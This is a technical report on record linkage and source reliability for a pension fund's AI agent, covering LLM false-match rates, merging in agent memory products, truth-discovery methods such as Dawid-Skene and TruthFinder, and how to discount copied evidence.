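| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.1% | 37.6% | 22.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.5% | 36.8% | 18.4% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.4% | 33.8% | 42.5% | 81.2% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 4.1% | 17.7% | 14.3% | 44.4% |
| Mistral-24B | 0.4% | 24.1% | 2.6% | 62.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.5% | 24.5% | 11% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.0% | 22.0% | 0% | 53% |

False matches rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points in the six open models, and by 24.0 and 22.0 points in the two Claude models, which ran without extended reasoning. The rise was similar in Sonnet 5 with its default reasoning, from 4.5% to 25.0%.

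The models also accepted far more genuine records, mostly because they had become more likely to accept any record rather than because they made better use of the extra information. The chance that an open model scores a genuine record above an impostor rose only from about 0.71 to between 0.75 and 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Han and colleagues raised the threshold for 16 members until false matches were no more common than with one, only Qwen3-32B still accepted clearly more genuine records than it had with a single member (51.6% against 42.5%).

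Several controls rule out simpler explanations for the rise in false matches. Repeating one record 16 times made the prompt just as long but lowered false matches in five of the six open models. Reversing the order of the members changed the rate by less than one point. The rise also appeared among impostors whose names differed from every name in the profile, and persisted when the records included street addresses.

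Han and colleagues suggest that the models give more weight to features a record shares with any member than to features it lacks. Each new member adds another city or another word in a name that an impostor might share. Three of the models accepted impostors that they would have rejected if they had compared them with each member separately. Mistral-24B accepted 24.1% of the impostors when it saw the whole profile, but only 7.3% when it compared them with each of the 16 members separately and a match with any one counted as acceptance.

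One false merge made further false merges more likely. Han and colleagues replaced one of four verified members with an impostor, then showed the models a second record from the impostor's company. Qwen2.5-32B accepted it in 55.1% of cases, compared with 30.8% when all four members were genuine. The increase was significant for all six open models, Haiku 5.5, and Sonnet 5 with reasoning, but not for Sonnet 5 without reasoning.

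The effect of profile size did not appear in a second dataset, of Czech and Bulgarian procurement notices with full addresses, where false matches changed by between −9.3 and +2.0 points. A single record was usually enough to identify a company, and the models accepted 77% to 99% of genuine records after seeing one member. But after seeing one member, the models also accepted 42% to 57% of the 60 impostors with the most similar names, and a false merge still led to others in nearly every test.

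A pension fund's records may be closer to the second dataset, because a full name and birth date identify most people fairly well. Nobody has shown this. All the records in the study describe companies, and the French results apply to companies with at least 17 entries. Short profiles may not be safe either, because four members were enough to produce most of the effect in the French data.

The best remedy was a stricter threshold chosen using labelled examples. Han and colleagues tested it on 2,572 easily confused records that arrived one at a time. They chose a threshold at which links to whole profiles were correct at least as often as links to each group's first record. On records they had not used to choose it, with five of the six models, this threshold found 1.3 to 2.1 times as many true links as the first-record method, with no detectable loss of accuracy. Neither setting a separate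 threshold for each profile size nor checking groups afterwards for records that didn't belong improved the results further.

The remedy has limits. The test could have missed a fall in precision of up to ten percentage points for some models. In groups of eight or more, Qwen2.5-32B gave a probability of at least 0.9999 to 83% of its wrong decisions, so no ordinary threshold could have caught them. The fund would also need labelled examples from its own files, which few organisations have.

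Changing how a model is asked about matches can shift its errors from false matches to missed ones. Fu, Mehrotra and colleagues (2025), in *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models*, asked a model to sort a set of records into groups. This worked best with nine records from four entities, and accuracy fell markedly with larger sets. If a record resembles something in another group more than it resembles the least similar record in its own, their program rearranges the set and asks again. When Han and colleagues used this style of question without the rest of the method, larger sets led to fewer false matches but many more missed ones. Anyone who changes how an agent asks about matches should therefore measure both errors again.

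### How agent memory products merge

An agent's memory can also merge records of different people. Several products extract names and facts from conversations and documents, then determine whether each name refers to someone already in memory.

According to Neo4j's *Entity resolution and deduplication*, Neo4j's library for agent memory merges a new mention into an existing entry if the match score is at least 0.90. If the score is between 0.85 and 0.90, it keeps both entries and adds a "pending" link between them for someone to review. Since version 0.7.0, the library has done this by default whenever it stores a message. The range for review resembles Fellegi and Sunter's middle zone, but the documentation warns that the scores are cutoffs and do not guarantee any level of precision.

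Before comparing names, the library removes titles and suffixes such as "Jr.", then scores two identical results as 1.0. Under these rules, the records of a father and son both named John Marsh would merge automatically. The same documentation rightly recommends using stable identifiers and not relying on names alone, but the default settings don't enforce this.

Zep, another memory service, is more cautious in principle. Zep's *How Graph Creation Works* says the service errs on the side of leaving duplicates when identity is unclear, because a wrong merge is hard to undo and a search will often find both duplicates anyway. Developers cannot tune or turn off the merging, according to Zep's *Entities*, but they can specify identity properties, such as a membership number. Zep then merges entries with matching values without relying on similarity, according to its *Deterministic entity dedupe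 and strict ontology extraction*.

Zep also keeps the original messages and documents, which would help someone trace a mistake. Its summaries are harder to repair because it writes each new summary of a person from the previous one and the latest facts. If a stranger's death were mistakenly merged into that person's record, it could remain in the summary through many later versions.

Cognee, an open-source memory tool, merges duplicates in a separate job that developers choose to run. Cognee's *Entity Deduplication* calls the job "destructive" and recommends a trial run and a backup first. The job deletes the duplicate entries, moves their connections to the one that remains and combines their descriptions. It also writes a report of what it merged, but if it merges too much, the documented remedy is to restore the backup. A fund that restored the backup a month after the merge would have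 to reconstruct everything its agent had learned since.

Some products avoid overwriting old memories. Mem0's *add memories* describes a process that only adds new memories, and Cloudflare's *how agent memory works* says the service keeps an old fact when a newer one replaces it. Google's Memory Bank may delete a memory that contradicts new information, but Google Cloud's *Generate memories* also describes a revision history and a setting that turns consolidation off.

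*MIRIX-2.0* (2026) describes its merge as "lossless" because it keeps the original entries' identifiers and all their names. But the merge keeps only the higher of the two admission scores, so a weakly supported entry takes on the score of a stronger one.

*MEMOIR* (2026) instructs the model to preserve both sides of any conflict rather than choose between them. The merged text replaces the originals only if at least 60% of a panel of model judges find that nothing was lost and at least 45% of the meaningful words survive. These checks help, but a merged text could pass both and still omit the one line that mentioned Bradford.

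### One profile or linked records

The best argument for merging is that missed matches also do harm. If a member's death is in one entry and his payments are in another, an agent that finds only the payment entry will keep paying. A single profile is also shorter than the separate records, which matters when an agent can read only a limited amount at once. In the French study, all six open models had better F1 scores when shown whole profiles than when shown only the first record of each group.

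The benefit of merging may be smaller than it looks. *PlugMem* (2026) merged related memories at two thresholds, and at the lower one 477 of 3,413 memories triggered a merge. Neither threshold materially changed how well the system answered questions. The questions came from a benchmark with fairly clean facts, so this is weak evidence about messy personal records.

A false merge is also harder to correct than a missed match. The fund can repair a missed match by adding a link. To undo a false merge, it has to work out which address, telephone number and date of death came from which man, and this may be impossible if the program kept only one value for each field. According to a talk at a conference run by AI Engineer (2026), a merged entry must also keep the source links of both originals, or the merge silently removes evidence.

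The alternative is to keep every record as its source made it and store the links separately. For each link, the fund would keep the probability, the fields that agreed and disagreed, the date, and the program or person that made the link. It can then build a profile whenever the agent needs one. If a link turns out to be wrong, someone deletes it and the program rebuilds the profile from the records that are still linked.

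Separate links also let the fund use different thresholds for different purposes. A probability of 0.72 is high enough to justify telephoning Marsh, but not stopping his pension. A merge imposes one threshold on every later use, including uses nobody anticipated when it was set.

Some agent memories already work partly this way. *H-Mem* (2026) merges entries for the same person but connects each one to the original text so the agent can check it before answering. It also has a weaker kind of link that helps with searching but does not mean two entries refer to the same person. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) keeps memories separate and links those that mention the same person. But it gives every such link a weight of exactly 1, however doubtful the match, so keeping the memories separate does little good.

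Linked records take up more of the agent's context than a merged record, and the agent has to combine them correctly every time. Splitting a profile also doesn't reverse what the agent did while the records were together, such as stopping a payment or noting that the member had died. The fund would need to log which links each action relied on, so that when it deletes a link, it can find every decision to reconsider.

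A merged profile is probably good enough for ordinary searches, as long as the original records still exist. Before a consequential action, the agent should read the original records. In the Marsh case, it would read the pension file and the register entry side by side, with the 0.72 attached to the link between them. It would read the pharmacy record separately, with its own source and date.

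## Which source to believe

Even when the fund knows which records describe a member, those records may give different values for the same field. Suppose three organisations each list an address for a member, and two of them agree. The simplest rule, majority vote, takes the value that most sources give.

### Counting votes

Majority vote works well when the sources are about equally accurate and make their mistakes independently. If three such sources are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if one source is right 95% of the time and the other two only 60%, the majority is right about 82% of the time, and the fund would do better to ignore the two weaker sources. Those two are wrong together 16% of the time, which makes the majority wrong even when the best source is right.

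Many organisations choose a rule for each field instead. Dong and Naumann (2009), in *Data Fusion*, give examples such as taking the birth date from one named source, taking the most recent address, and exporting the conflicting values for someone else to settle. They also suggest choosing the postcode that goes with the chosen city, so that a profile doesn't combine parts of two addresses. Such rules are easy to explain to a member, but someone has to know in advance which source is best for each field, and the most recent address may be wrong.

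### Judging a source by its other statements

Truth discovery methods jointly estimate the true values and each source's reliability, which is the probability that its statement of a given kind is true. The reasoning is circular, because a source is reliable if its statements are mostly true, and a statement is probably true if reliable sources make it. These methods can still work because most sources make statements about many things.

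*Towards an axiomatic approach to truth discovery* (Singleton and Booth, 2022) gives an example in which four workers label two images. Only workers S and T label the first image, and they disagree, so a vote is tied. On the second image, T agrees with the other two workers and S disagrees with all three. That makes T look more trustworthy, which is a reason to prefer T's label for the first image.

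Singleton and Booth then listed four properties a truth discovery method might have. Coherence means a source ranks higher when its claims are more believable, and a claim ranks higher when its sources are more trustworthy. Symmetry means names don't affect the ranking. Monotonicity means a claim ranks higher when another source supports it. Per-object independence means the answer to one question depends only on claims about that question. They proved that no method can have all four properties.

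If a method judges the two images separately, symmetry forces a tie on the first, and monotonicity ranks the majority's label higher on the second. T's claims are then better than S's overall, so coherence ranks T above S. But coherence then also ranks T's label for the first image above S's, which contradicts the tie.

Singleton and Booth would give up per-object independence. Majority vote keeps it but fails coherence. Giving up independence seems right, but it is awkward for a pension fund, whose conclusion about one member can then change when sources disagree about other members. Nobody could explain such a decision from the member's own file, so the fund would need to store the reliability figures it used alongside the records.

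Some of these properties also assume that sources are honest and independent. If a source deliberately lists false values, its support should make a claim less believable, which violates monotonicity.

### Dawid and Skene's error rates

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed an early statistical method for this problem. They wanted to estimate how often each observer made errors in patient records without knowing the true answers.

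The model gives each source a table of error rates, with one row for each possible true value. For example, a hypothetical death register misses some deaths but rarely lists a living person as dead.

| Member's true status | Register lists a death | Register lists no death |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | 80% | 20% |
| Alive | 1% | 99% |

The register is 80 times more likely to list a death if the member is dead than if he is alive, but only about five times more likely to list no death if he is alive than if he is dead. A single reliability figure would hide this difference, which matters to a fund that relies on the register both to stop payments and to continue them.

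The method estimates the error rates by expectation-maximisation, the procedure that linkage programs use to estimate m and u. The program usually starts by setting the probability of each answer to the share of sources that give it. If two sources list a member as alive and a third lists him as dead, the starting probability that he is alive is two-thirds. The program therefore counts two-thirds of an error against the third source and one-third against each of the others. After doing this for every member, it uses the resulting error rates, and how common each status is, to recalculate the probability that each member is alive. It repeats both steps until the figures settle. A source that often disagrees with the others is gradually given less weight.

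The key assumption is that the sources' answers are independent given the true answer (*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, 2019). Sources that copy from each other violate this assumption.

Small samples cause another problem. According to Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, the standard procedure often estimates error rates of exactly 0 or 1, as it did in Dawid and Skene's own paper. A register with no detected errors in ten entries would count as infallible, and a single statement from it would override any number of other sources. Pullin and colleagues' program avoids this by adding the equivalent of roughly eight imaginary ratings for each true category, 60% of them correct. The register's estimated reliability after ten correct entries is then about 82%.

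### TruthFinder

Yin, Han and Yu published TruthFinder in 2007 to choose between conflicting facts on websites. It gives each website one trust score, which is the average confidence in the facts it lists. The confidence in a fact is the chance that at least one of the websites listing it is right. TruthFinder recalculates the trust scores and the confidences in turn until they stop changing. Similar values also raise each other's confidence, so a site listing "J. Marsh" somewhat raises the confidence in "Jon Marsh".

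If two websites with trust scores of 0.6 list the same address, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.84. If a third website with a score of 0.9 lists a different address, the chance that it is right is 0.9. These probabilities can't both be correct if the member has only one address, because they add up to more than 1. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) point out in *Integrating Conflicting Data* that this calculation ignores the websites that list something else.

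Yin, Han and Yu noticed that TruthFinder's confidences were too high and added a factor to reduce them, but this didn't solve the problem. Dong and colleagues tested TruthFinder, without its adjustment for similar values, on lists of authors from online bookshops. It estimated that the shops were right 91% of the time on average, but checking against the books' covers showed that they were right 54% of the time.

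### Why the number of possible mistakes matters

Dong and colleagues' own method does take the other sources into account. Suppose a field has one true value and n possible false ones, and a source with reliability A lists the true value with probability A and each false value with probability (1 − A)/n. The likelihood ratio for the value the source lists, compared with any other value, is then nA/(1 − A).

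The method adds the natural logarithms of these ratios, so each source contributes ln(nA/(1 − A)) to the value it supports. The method then selects the value with the highest total. In the table, one source with a reliability of 0.9 disagrees with two matching sources that each have a reliability of 0.6.

| Possible false values | Single source | Agreeing pair | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 10 | ln 90 = 4.5 | ln 15 + ln 15 = 5.4 | The pair, by 2.5 to 1 |
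| n = 1 | ln 9 = 2.2 | ln 1.5 + ln 1.5 = 0.8 | The single source, by 4 to 1 |

The difference comes from how easily two wrong sources can agree. If a question has only one wrong answer, two wrong sources must both give it, so agreement between two sources is weak evidence that they are right. If there are ten wrong answers, two wrong sources will choose the same one only a tenth of the time, so agreement is much stronger evidence. In this example, the two sides are equal when n is 4.

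A pension fund should weigh sources differently depending on the field. Whether a member is alive has only one wrong answer, so a good source should usually outweigh two mediocre ones. But there are many possible wrong dates of death, so two mediocre sources are unlikely to give the same one independently. If both give 3 November, the fund should take that date seriously even if a better source gives another.

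The formula treats all false values as equally likely, but some mistakes are much more common than others. Dong and colleagues give outdated values as an example and offer a version of the method that allows for this. Suppose n is 10 and the pair lists the member's previous address, which accounts for half of all wrong addresses. The chance that both sources make this mistake is 0.2 × 0.2, not the basic formula's 0.04 × 0.04. The odds change from 2.5 to 1 in favor of the pair to 10 to 1 in favor of the single source.

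The formula also treats all values as equally probable at the start. This is reasonable for addresses, but not for whether a member is alive, because about 97% of the fund's members are. If a source with a reliability of 0.9 for both living and dead members lists someone as dead, the odds of death are 9 × 3/97, or about 0.28 to 1, so the source is probably wrong. Dawid and Skene's method avoids this error by estimating how common each value is.

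Dong and colleagues estimate reliabilities with the same kind of loop as the other methods. They start every source at the same reliability and calculate the probability of each value. Then they set each source's reliability to the average probability of the values it lists, and repeat.

They tried the method on 24,364 listings of 1,263 books from 877 bookshops and checked the resulting author lists against the covers of 100 books. Majority vote found the correct author list for 71% of them. Weighting the shops by reliability raised this to 79%, and also allowing for copying and for similar values raised it to 89%. The full version of TruthFinder reached 83%, so it usually chose the right value despite its poor estimates of reliability.

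### A test on stock and flight websites

In 2012, Li and colleagues compared 15 truth discovery methods with majority vote, using the stock and flight data described earlier. They had collected data on 1,000 stocks from 55 websites every weekday in July 2011, and on 1,200 flights from 38 websites every day in December. They treated the majority value among five well-known financial sites as correct for 200 stocks, and the values on the airlines' own websites as correct for 100 flights.

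The websites' reliability ranged from 54% to 97% for stocks, excluding one site that had stopped updating, and from 43% to 99% for flights. The table shows the share of values that some of the methods got right on one day. Each method first used its own estimates of the websites' reliability, then figures that the researchers had measured against the correct values.

| Method | Stocks, estimated | Stocks, measured | Flights, estimated | Flights, measured |
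|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90.8% | – | 86.4% | – |
| TruthFinder | 91.1% | 92.3% | 79.3% | 95.7% |
| Formula of Dong and colleagues | 89.9% | 91.0% | 86.8% | 91.0% |
| Same, with similar values and a reliability for each field | 93.0% | 94.8% | 83.3% | 95.2% |
| Same, with similar values and allowance for copying | 89.2% | 95.8% | 94.3% | 96.0% |

When the methods had to estimate each website's reliability, only five of the 15 beat majority vote on stocks, and only four did on flights. When they were given measured reliabilities, all 15 beat it on both. This suggests that the problem was mostly the estimates rather than the formulas. On flights, groups of poor websites shared the same data, so they agreed with each other and looked reliable. The results with measured reliabilities are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same correct values to measure the websites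 and to score the methods.

Adding websites did not always help either. Li and colleagues added them one at a time, starting with those that supplied the most correct values. Most methods did best with the first five stock websites or the first nine flight websites, and got worse as more were added. For stocks, the best combination of websites was no better than the best single website, which supplied 93% of the correct values.

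The results are old, and they concern websites rather than official registers. The stock values treated as correct came from a vote, which favored methods that tended to agree with popular sites. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017) compared twelve truth discovery methods and found that such comparisons are biased when correct values are known for only a few items. A fund that chose a method by checking a few dozen members could easily choose the wrong one.

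### When most sources are wrong

Without any known answers, a program cannot tell a mostly right set of sources from a mostly wrong one. Suppose three sources are each right 30% of the time on yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree 58% of the time, because 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.58. Sources that are right 70% of the time agree just as often. If the program reverses every answer it believes to be true and changes its estimate of each source's reliability from 30% to 70%, its new estimates fit the records as well as the old ones.

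Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that more than one explanation fits the data equally well, however much data there is. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists the assumptions researchers usually make to get around it: that every source is right at least half the time, that the sources are right at least half the time on average, or that one particular source is. The imaginary ratings in Pullin and colleagues' program have a similar purpose. All of these are assumptions that the records being compared cannot confirm.

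Outside knowledge can help identify unreliable sources. If sources were right only 30% of the time about who was alive, they would list about two thirds of the fund's members as dead, and somebody would notice. A mistake about addresses would be harder to spot. If most sources still list a member's old address, the one source with the new address will look unreliable. Li and colleagues examined 20 mistakes made by the method that performed best on flight data. In 7 of them, more than half of the websites had listed the wrong value.

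The fund's best remedy is to confirm some members' details directly, for example by telephoning a random sample, and compare every source with the results. The sample should include members whose records agree, because otherwise the fund would miss errors that all the sources share.

Even with good sources, a method that learns how reliable each source is can do worse than a majority vote. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes a case with two groups of workers that doesn't fit Dawid and Skene's model. As the data grows, the error rate falls much faster for majority vote than for Dawid and Skene's method. Majority vote depends less on having the right model of how sources make mistakes, so it is worth running as a check. If the two methods disagree about many members, someone should find out why.

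### Reliability by field and by date

A death register may be very reliable about the date of death, which a doctor has certified, and less reliable about the address, which a relative may have given from memory. One reliability figure for the whole register would be too low for the date and too high for the address.

Agents should estimate each source's reliability separately for each field. When Li and colleagues did this, the average share of correct values over the month rose from 93.2% to 94.1% for stocks and from 86.6% to 95.6% for flights. But on the single day shown in their table, the share for flights fell from 84.4% to 83.3%. Dividing the data by field leaves fewer statements for each estimate, so a small source may not provide enough. Reliability can also vary within a field. For example, a register might record nearly all deaths in England but miss most deaths abroad.

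Some sources look unreliable because they use different definitions. Bloomberg was right only 83% of the time in the stock data, while the other four leading financial sites were all above 90%. Li and colleagues thought Bloomberg might be calculating some figures differently. An agent that lowered Bloomberg's reliability score for every field would waste good information.

More than one value may also be correct. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that most methods assume a single truth, and that some count a source's value as a vote against every other value. If a member has two telephone numbers and two sources each list a different one, such a method would treat the sources as contradicting each other and could rate both as less reliable, although neither made a mistake.

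Time causes a similar problem. Dong and colleagues designed their method for facts that rarely change, such as who wrote a book, and used records collected at one moment. The stock website that stopped updating at the start of June 2011 was right only 6% of the time in July. Its old figures may have been accurate in May, and might still be the best answer to a question about that month. A record that lists someone as a foreign citizen may be correct when made and wrong after the person naturalises.

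The fund can avoid some false conflicts by attaching a date to every statement. "Alive" in a file last updated in June means "alive in June", which doesn't contradict a death on 3 November. A statement that the member was alive on 20 November does contradict it, because death is permanent. An address can change, so a later address doesn't show that an earlier one was wrong. The agent should therefore discard statements that have no bearing on the relevant date, then compare the reliability of the remaining sources.

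### Source reliability for language models

Many agents find documents by searching, and an ordinary search ranks them by relevance to the question, not by the reliability of their source. A false document that closely matches the question can therefore rank first.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) adapts truth discovery to this setting. Its program, RA-RAG, has a language model answer a set of test questions several times, each time using documents from only one source. It discards answers that the documents don't support and groups answers that mean the same thing. It then takes a vote, estimates each source's reliability from how often its answers matched the winning ones, and repeats the vote with sources weighted by reliability. To answer a new question, the program consults only the few most reliable sources that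 have relevant documents.

Hwang and colleagues tested this on three sets of 1,600 questions, using 200 from each set to estimate reliability. They simulated the sources, each with a fixed chance of supplying true information. That chance averaged 60% in one version, and in a harsher version it was either 10% or 90% for each source. When sources differed in reliability, RA-RAG consistently did better than ordinary search and unweighted voting. This is encouraging, but simulated sources with fixed error rates are easier to assess than real records, whose reliability varies by field and date.

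The weights could also lead to wrong answers on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a member is alive. RA-RAG calculates a source's weight by multiplying its reliability by the number of sources and subtracting one. With nine sources, a reliability of 0.9 gives a weight of 7.1, and a reliability of 0.6 gives 4.4. Two agreeing sources at 0.6 would outvote one at 0.9, by 8.8 to 7.1. The formula of Dong and colleagues instead favours the single source, at odds of 4 to 1. The number of sources is a poor substitute for the number of possible wrong answers. Hwang and colleagues mention that the multiplier can be limited. A fund using the method for yes-or-no questions should set it to two, which makes the single source win by 0.8 to 0.4.

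More recent work uses reliability at different stages. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) ranks search results by multiplying each document's relevance by its source's reliability, and tests how well this lowers the rank of misleading passages the researchers had planted. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses reliability to guide the model's chain of reasoning. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) concentrates on making reliability scores harder to tamper with, which doesn't make them accurate.

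Ranking search results by reliability is risky before a consequential action. If the results omit a low-scoring source, the agent never learns that it disagreed with the others. In the Marsh case, a search that favoured official registers might return the death entry and leave out the pharmacy record. It is safer for the agent to retrieve all the records first and then weigh them by reliability.

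### What the pharmacy record adds

The probability that the entry in the death register belongs to the fund's member is 0.72. We assume that the entry correctly records a death on 3 November, that the member is alive if the entry belongs to someone else, and that the pharmacy record is certainly the member's. The probability that the member is dead is then also 0.72 before the fund considers the pharmacy record.

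The pharmacy record lists a collection on 20 November. Suppose Marsh has a monthly prescription. If he is alive, there is a 60% chance of a collection between 4 and 20 November. If he is dead, there is a 5% chance, because a neighbour or relative might have collected the prescription. The collection is therefore 12 times as probable if he is alive.

Of 1,000 members in the same position as Marsh before anyone checks the pharmacy, 720 would be dead and 280 alive. The pharmacy would have a record of a collection for 36 of the dead (5%) and 168 of the living (60%). Of the 204 members with a collection, 36 are dead, so the pharmacy record lowers the probability that Marsh is dead from 0.72 to about 0.18. Dividing the odds of death, 2.6 to 1, by 12 (the ratio of 60% to 5%) gives the same answer.

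The calculation assumes that the register is right, so this fall comes entirely from doubt about whether the entry belongs to this member. A fund that simply ranked its sources would probably have believed the register and stopped the payments.

If the pharmacy had listed no collection, that would have been weaker evidence. It would have raised the probability of death from 0.72 to about 0.86, because 40% of living members would also have collected nothing in those 17 days.

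The result depends much more on the pharmacy figures than on the assumption about the register. If 5% of register entries wrongly listed a living person as dead, the probability that Marsh is dead would fall only from 0.18 to about 0.15. But if his daughter usually collects his prescriptions, the chance of a collection after his death might be 20% instead of 5%. A collection would then be only three times as likely if he were alive as if he were dead, and the probability of death would be about 0.46. The fund would learn more by asking the pharmacy who usually collects the prescription than by investigating how often the register is wrong.

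## When agreeing sources are not independent

Suppose the fund's agent puts the probability that Marsh is dead at 0.18, then finds two more records, one from his bank and one from a credit bureau, that list him as deceased. Across all customers, each of these flags is 20 times as common among the dead as among the living. Multiplying the odds of death, 0.21 to 1, by 20 gives 4.3 to 1, and doing so again gives about 86 to 1. The probability would then be about 0.99, above the 0.98 that the fund requires before it stops a pension.

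But the bank's and the bureau's flags come from a single match. A data supplier compared a list of names with the death register, linked John Marsh of Bradford to Jon Marsh of Leeds, and sold the result to both. The fund has already counted that register entry. The supplier compared only names and birth dates, which the fund had also compared, so the flags would exist whether or not the two records describe one man. Their likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 0.18.

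The figure of 20 is right for a customer chosen at random, because few living people have the same birth date and nearly the same full name as someone in the register. The fund already knows that the register has an entry that closely matches Marsh, so the figure is wrong in this case. The flags would add evidence only if the supplier had compared something the fund had not, such as a national insurance number.

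### What independence means

Two sources are independent given the truth if, once you know the true value, one source's statement gives no further information about the other's. Good sources can be independent and still agree often, because both are usually right. They are not independent if they tend to be wrong about the same people. Suppose two files each list 5% of living members as dead. If their errors are independent, 0.25% of living members will appear as dead in both files, compared with 5% if both files copy the same feed.

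Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives the example of three analysts who all predict that a firm will default. In one version, the first has read the firm's audited accounts, the second has payment data from its banks, and the third has interviewed its suppliers. In the other, all three write different and detailed arguments based on the same credit-rating report. The analysts agree in both versions, but in the second they have only one piece of evidence. Bara calls such shared upstream evidence a root.

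A second report from the same source isn't always redundant, since two people can read the same long file and notice different facts. Reports may also fail to be independent even when their sources are separate. Two organisations could use different death lists and still confuse the same pair of twins, because both match records on surname and birth date.

*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a similar failure in a catalogue of satellites. The catalogue's developers checked their results in two separate ways, but both checks used the same table of status codes, so where the table was wrong, both repeated the error. The errors were found only when someone checked the definitions in the source catalogue.

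### How much partly dependent reports are worth

Sources that depend on each other usually do so only partly. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites a standard result for measurements with normally distributed errors of equal variance. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, then k sources are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. Four sources with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 1.6 independent sources, and no number of sources with that correlation is worth more than two.

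In more than 20,000 calls, Bara had a language-model agent read invented documents and report what they showed. A program then combined the reports as if they were independent and gave a range for the true value. With one report, the range contained the true value 94% of the time. With 32 reports on the same document, the range became so narrow that it contained the true value only 26% of the time. The problem disappeared when the reports came from 16 separate documents.

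Removing reports that look alike is a poor remedy. Bara proved that a program given only the reports cannot, in general, distinguish copies from independent confirmation. In the experiment, a program grouped similar reports, and the number of groups changed by 1.4 when the reports' presentation changed but by only 0.04 when the number of underlying documents quadrupled.

Telling a language model to count each source once can also backfire. Shao and colleagues gave four models 2,976 puzzles in which two sources each made three reports, and calculated the exact answer to each puzzle. A source's three reports were worth one report if they were copies, 1.7 if their errors had a correlation of 0.3, and three if their errors were independent.

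On the puzzles with independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without the instruction. When given the instruction, they followed it perfectly, and their probabilities were typically off by about 21 percentage points. The instruction hurt Claude Haiku 5.5's performance when the reports were independent and improved it when they were copies. An agent therefore needs to be told how the reports depend on each other, and someone should test the instruction on the model that will receive it.

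### Detecting copying from shared mistakes

Sources rarely disclose that they copy, but Dong and colleagues developed a way to infer copying from the values two sources list. A shared false value is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared true one, because two independent sources would seldom make the same mistake, while two careful sources would both find the true value.

The calculation uses three quantities: the chance ε that a source working independently is wrong, the number n of possible wrong values, and the share c of its values that a copier copies. The table shows the results for ε = 0.2, n = 10 and c = 0.8.

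| For one item, the two sources list | Chance if independent | Chance if one copies | Likelihood ratio for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true value | 64% | 76.8% | 1.2 |
| The same false value | 0.4% | 16.1% | 40 |
| Different values | 35.6% | 7.1% | 0.2 |

Suppose two files list addresses for ten members and agree on eight, and the fund initially estimates a 20% chance that one file was copied from the other. If all eight shared addresses are right, the chance of copying falls to 4%. If two of the eight are wrong, it rises to 98%, even though the number of matching addresses is the same.

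Nobody knows at the start which shared values are false, so Dong and colleagues alternate between estimating which sources copy and which values are true. In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers, and two of the sources copy from a third with a few changes. A majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong.

In the first round, the method estimates an 87% chance of copying between the two independent sources, because they agree on three employers. Once it has provisional answers, it identifies all three shared values as true, and the estimate falls to 18%. The estimate stays at 97% or more among the three sources that share false values. Ignoring the copied votes gives the right employer for four of the five researchers, and also weighting sources by accuracy gives the right employer for all five.

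The method still gives a copier some weight, because it may add information of its own. With c at 0.8, a source that certainly copies another counts as a fifth of a vote. Differences in accuracy within a file can also show who copied. According to *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009), a source is probably a partial copier if the part it shares with another source is much more or less accurate than the rest.

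On the bookshop listings described earlier, allowing for copying alone raised the share of correct author lists from 71% to 83%, a bigger gain than weighting shops by accuracy alone. A majority vote among the ten shops that others seemed to copy most was right for only 58% of the books. In simulations with many copiers, methods that weighted sources by accuracy but ignored copying did worse than a simple vote, because copied mistakes made the copiers look accurate.

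### Where detection fails

The method detects little copying when the copied source is accurate because, as *A Survey on Truth Discovery* notes, such copying leaves few shared mistakes to find. This does little harm to most members, whose copied values will be right, but it leaves the fund overconfident about the few whose values are wrong.

Sources can also share a mistake without copying, for example when they both list a member's previous address. Dong and colleagues designed a version of the method that treats common mistakes as weaker evidence of copying, but someone has to know or estimate how common those mistakes are.

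Shared mistakes are weaker evidence of copying in yes-or-no fields because two sources that are both wrong must give the same answer. The model was designed for fields with several possible wrong values, and setting n to 1 reduces the likelihood ratio for a shared mistake from 40 to about 4. In the example of the ten addresses, this would lower the chance of copying from 98% to about one in three. Shared mistakes are still informative when mistakes are rare. If independent files were wrong about who is alive only 1% of the time, a shared mistake would have a ratio of about 80. If both the bank and the bureau listed a few living members as dead, that would strongly suggest a common feed.

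The fund would need many members' records to find those cases. It cannot tell from Marsh's file alone whether the two flags are independent, because nobody yet knows whether they are wrong.

Copying is also harder to detect when people try to hide it. In one simulation by Dong and colleagues, 1,000 false sources that were complete copies of each other failed to overturn a single true value, but fewer than ten were enough when they looked more like independent sources.

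### Recorded provenance

If the bank's file names the supplier as the source of its flag, and the supplier's records name the death register, the fund can see the copying without having to infer it. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), a paper on agents with long-term memory, proposes a strict rule under which two statements count as independent only if the agent can trace each to at least one accepted original source and they share no original source. A hundred summaries of one document would then count once, and a statement of unknown origin could not confirm anything.

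Under this rule, the bank and bureau flags fail because both trace back to the register, while the pharmacy record passes because it began at a pharmacy counter. Unlike statistical detection, the rule works on a single member and on a yes-or-no field, and it works just as well when the copied source is accurate.

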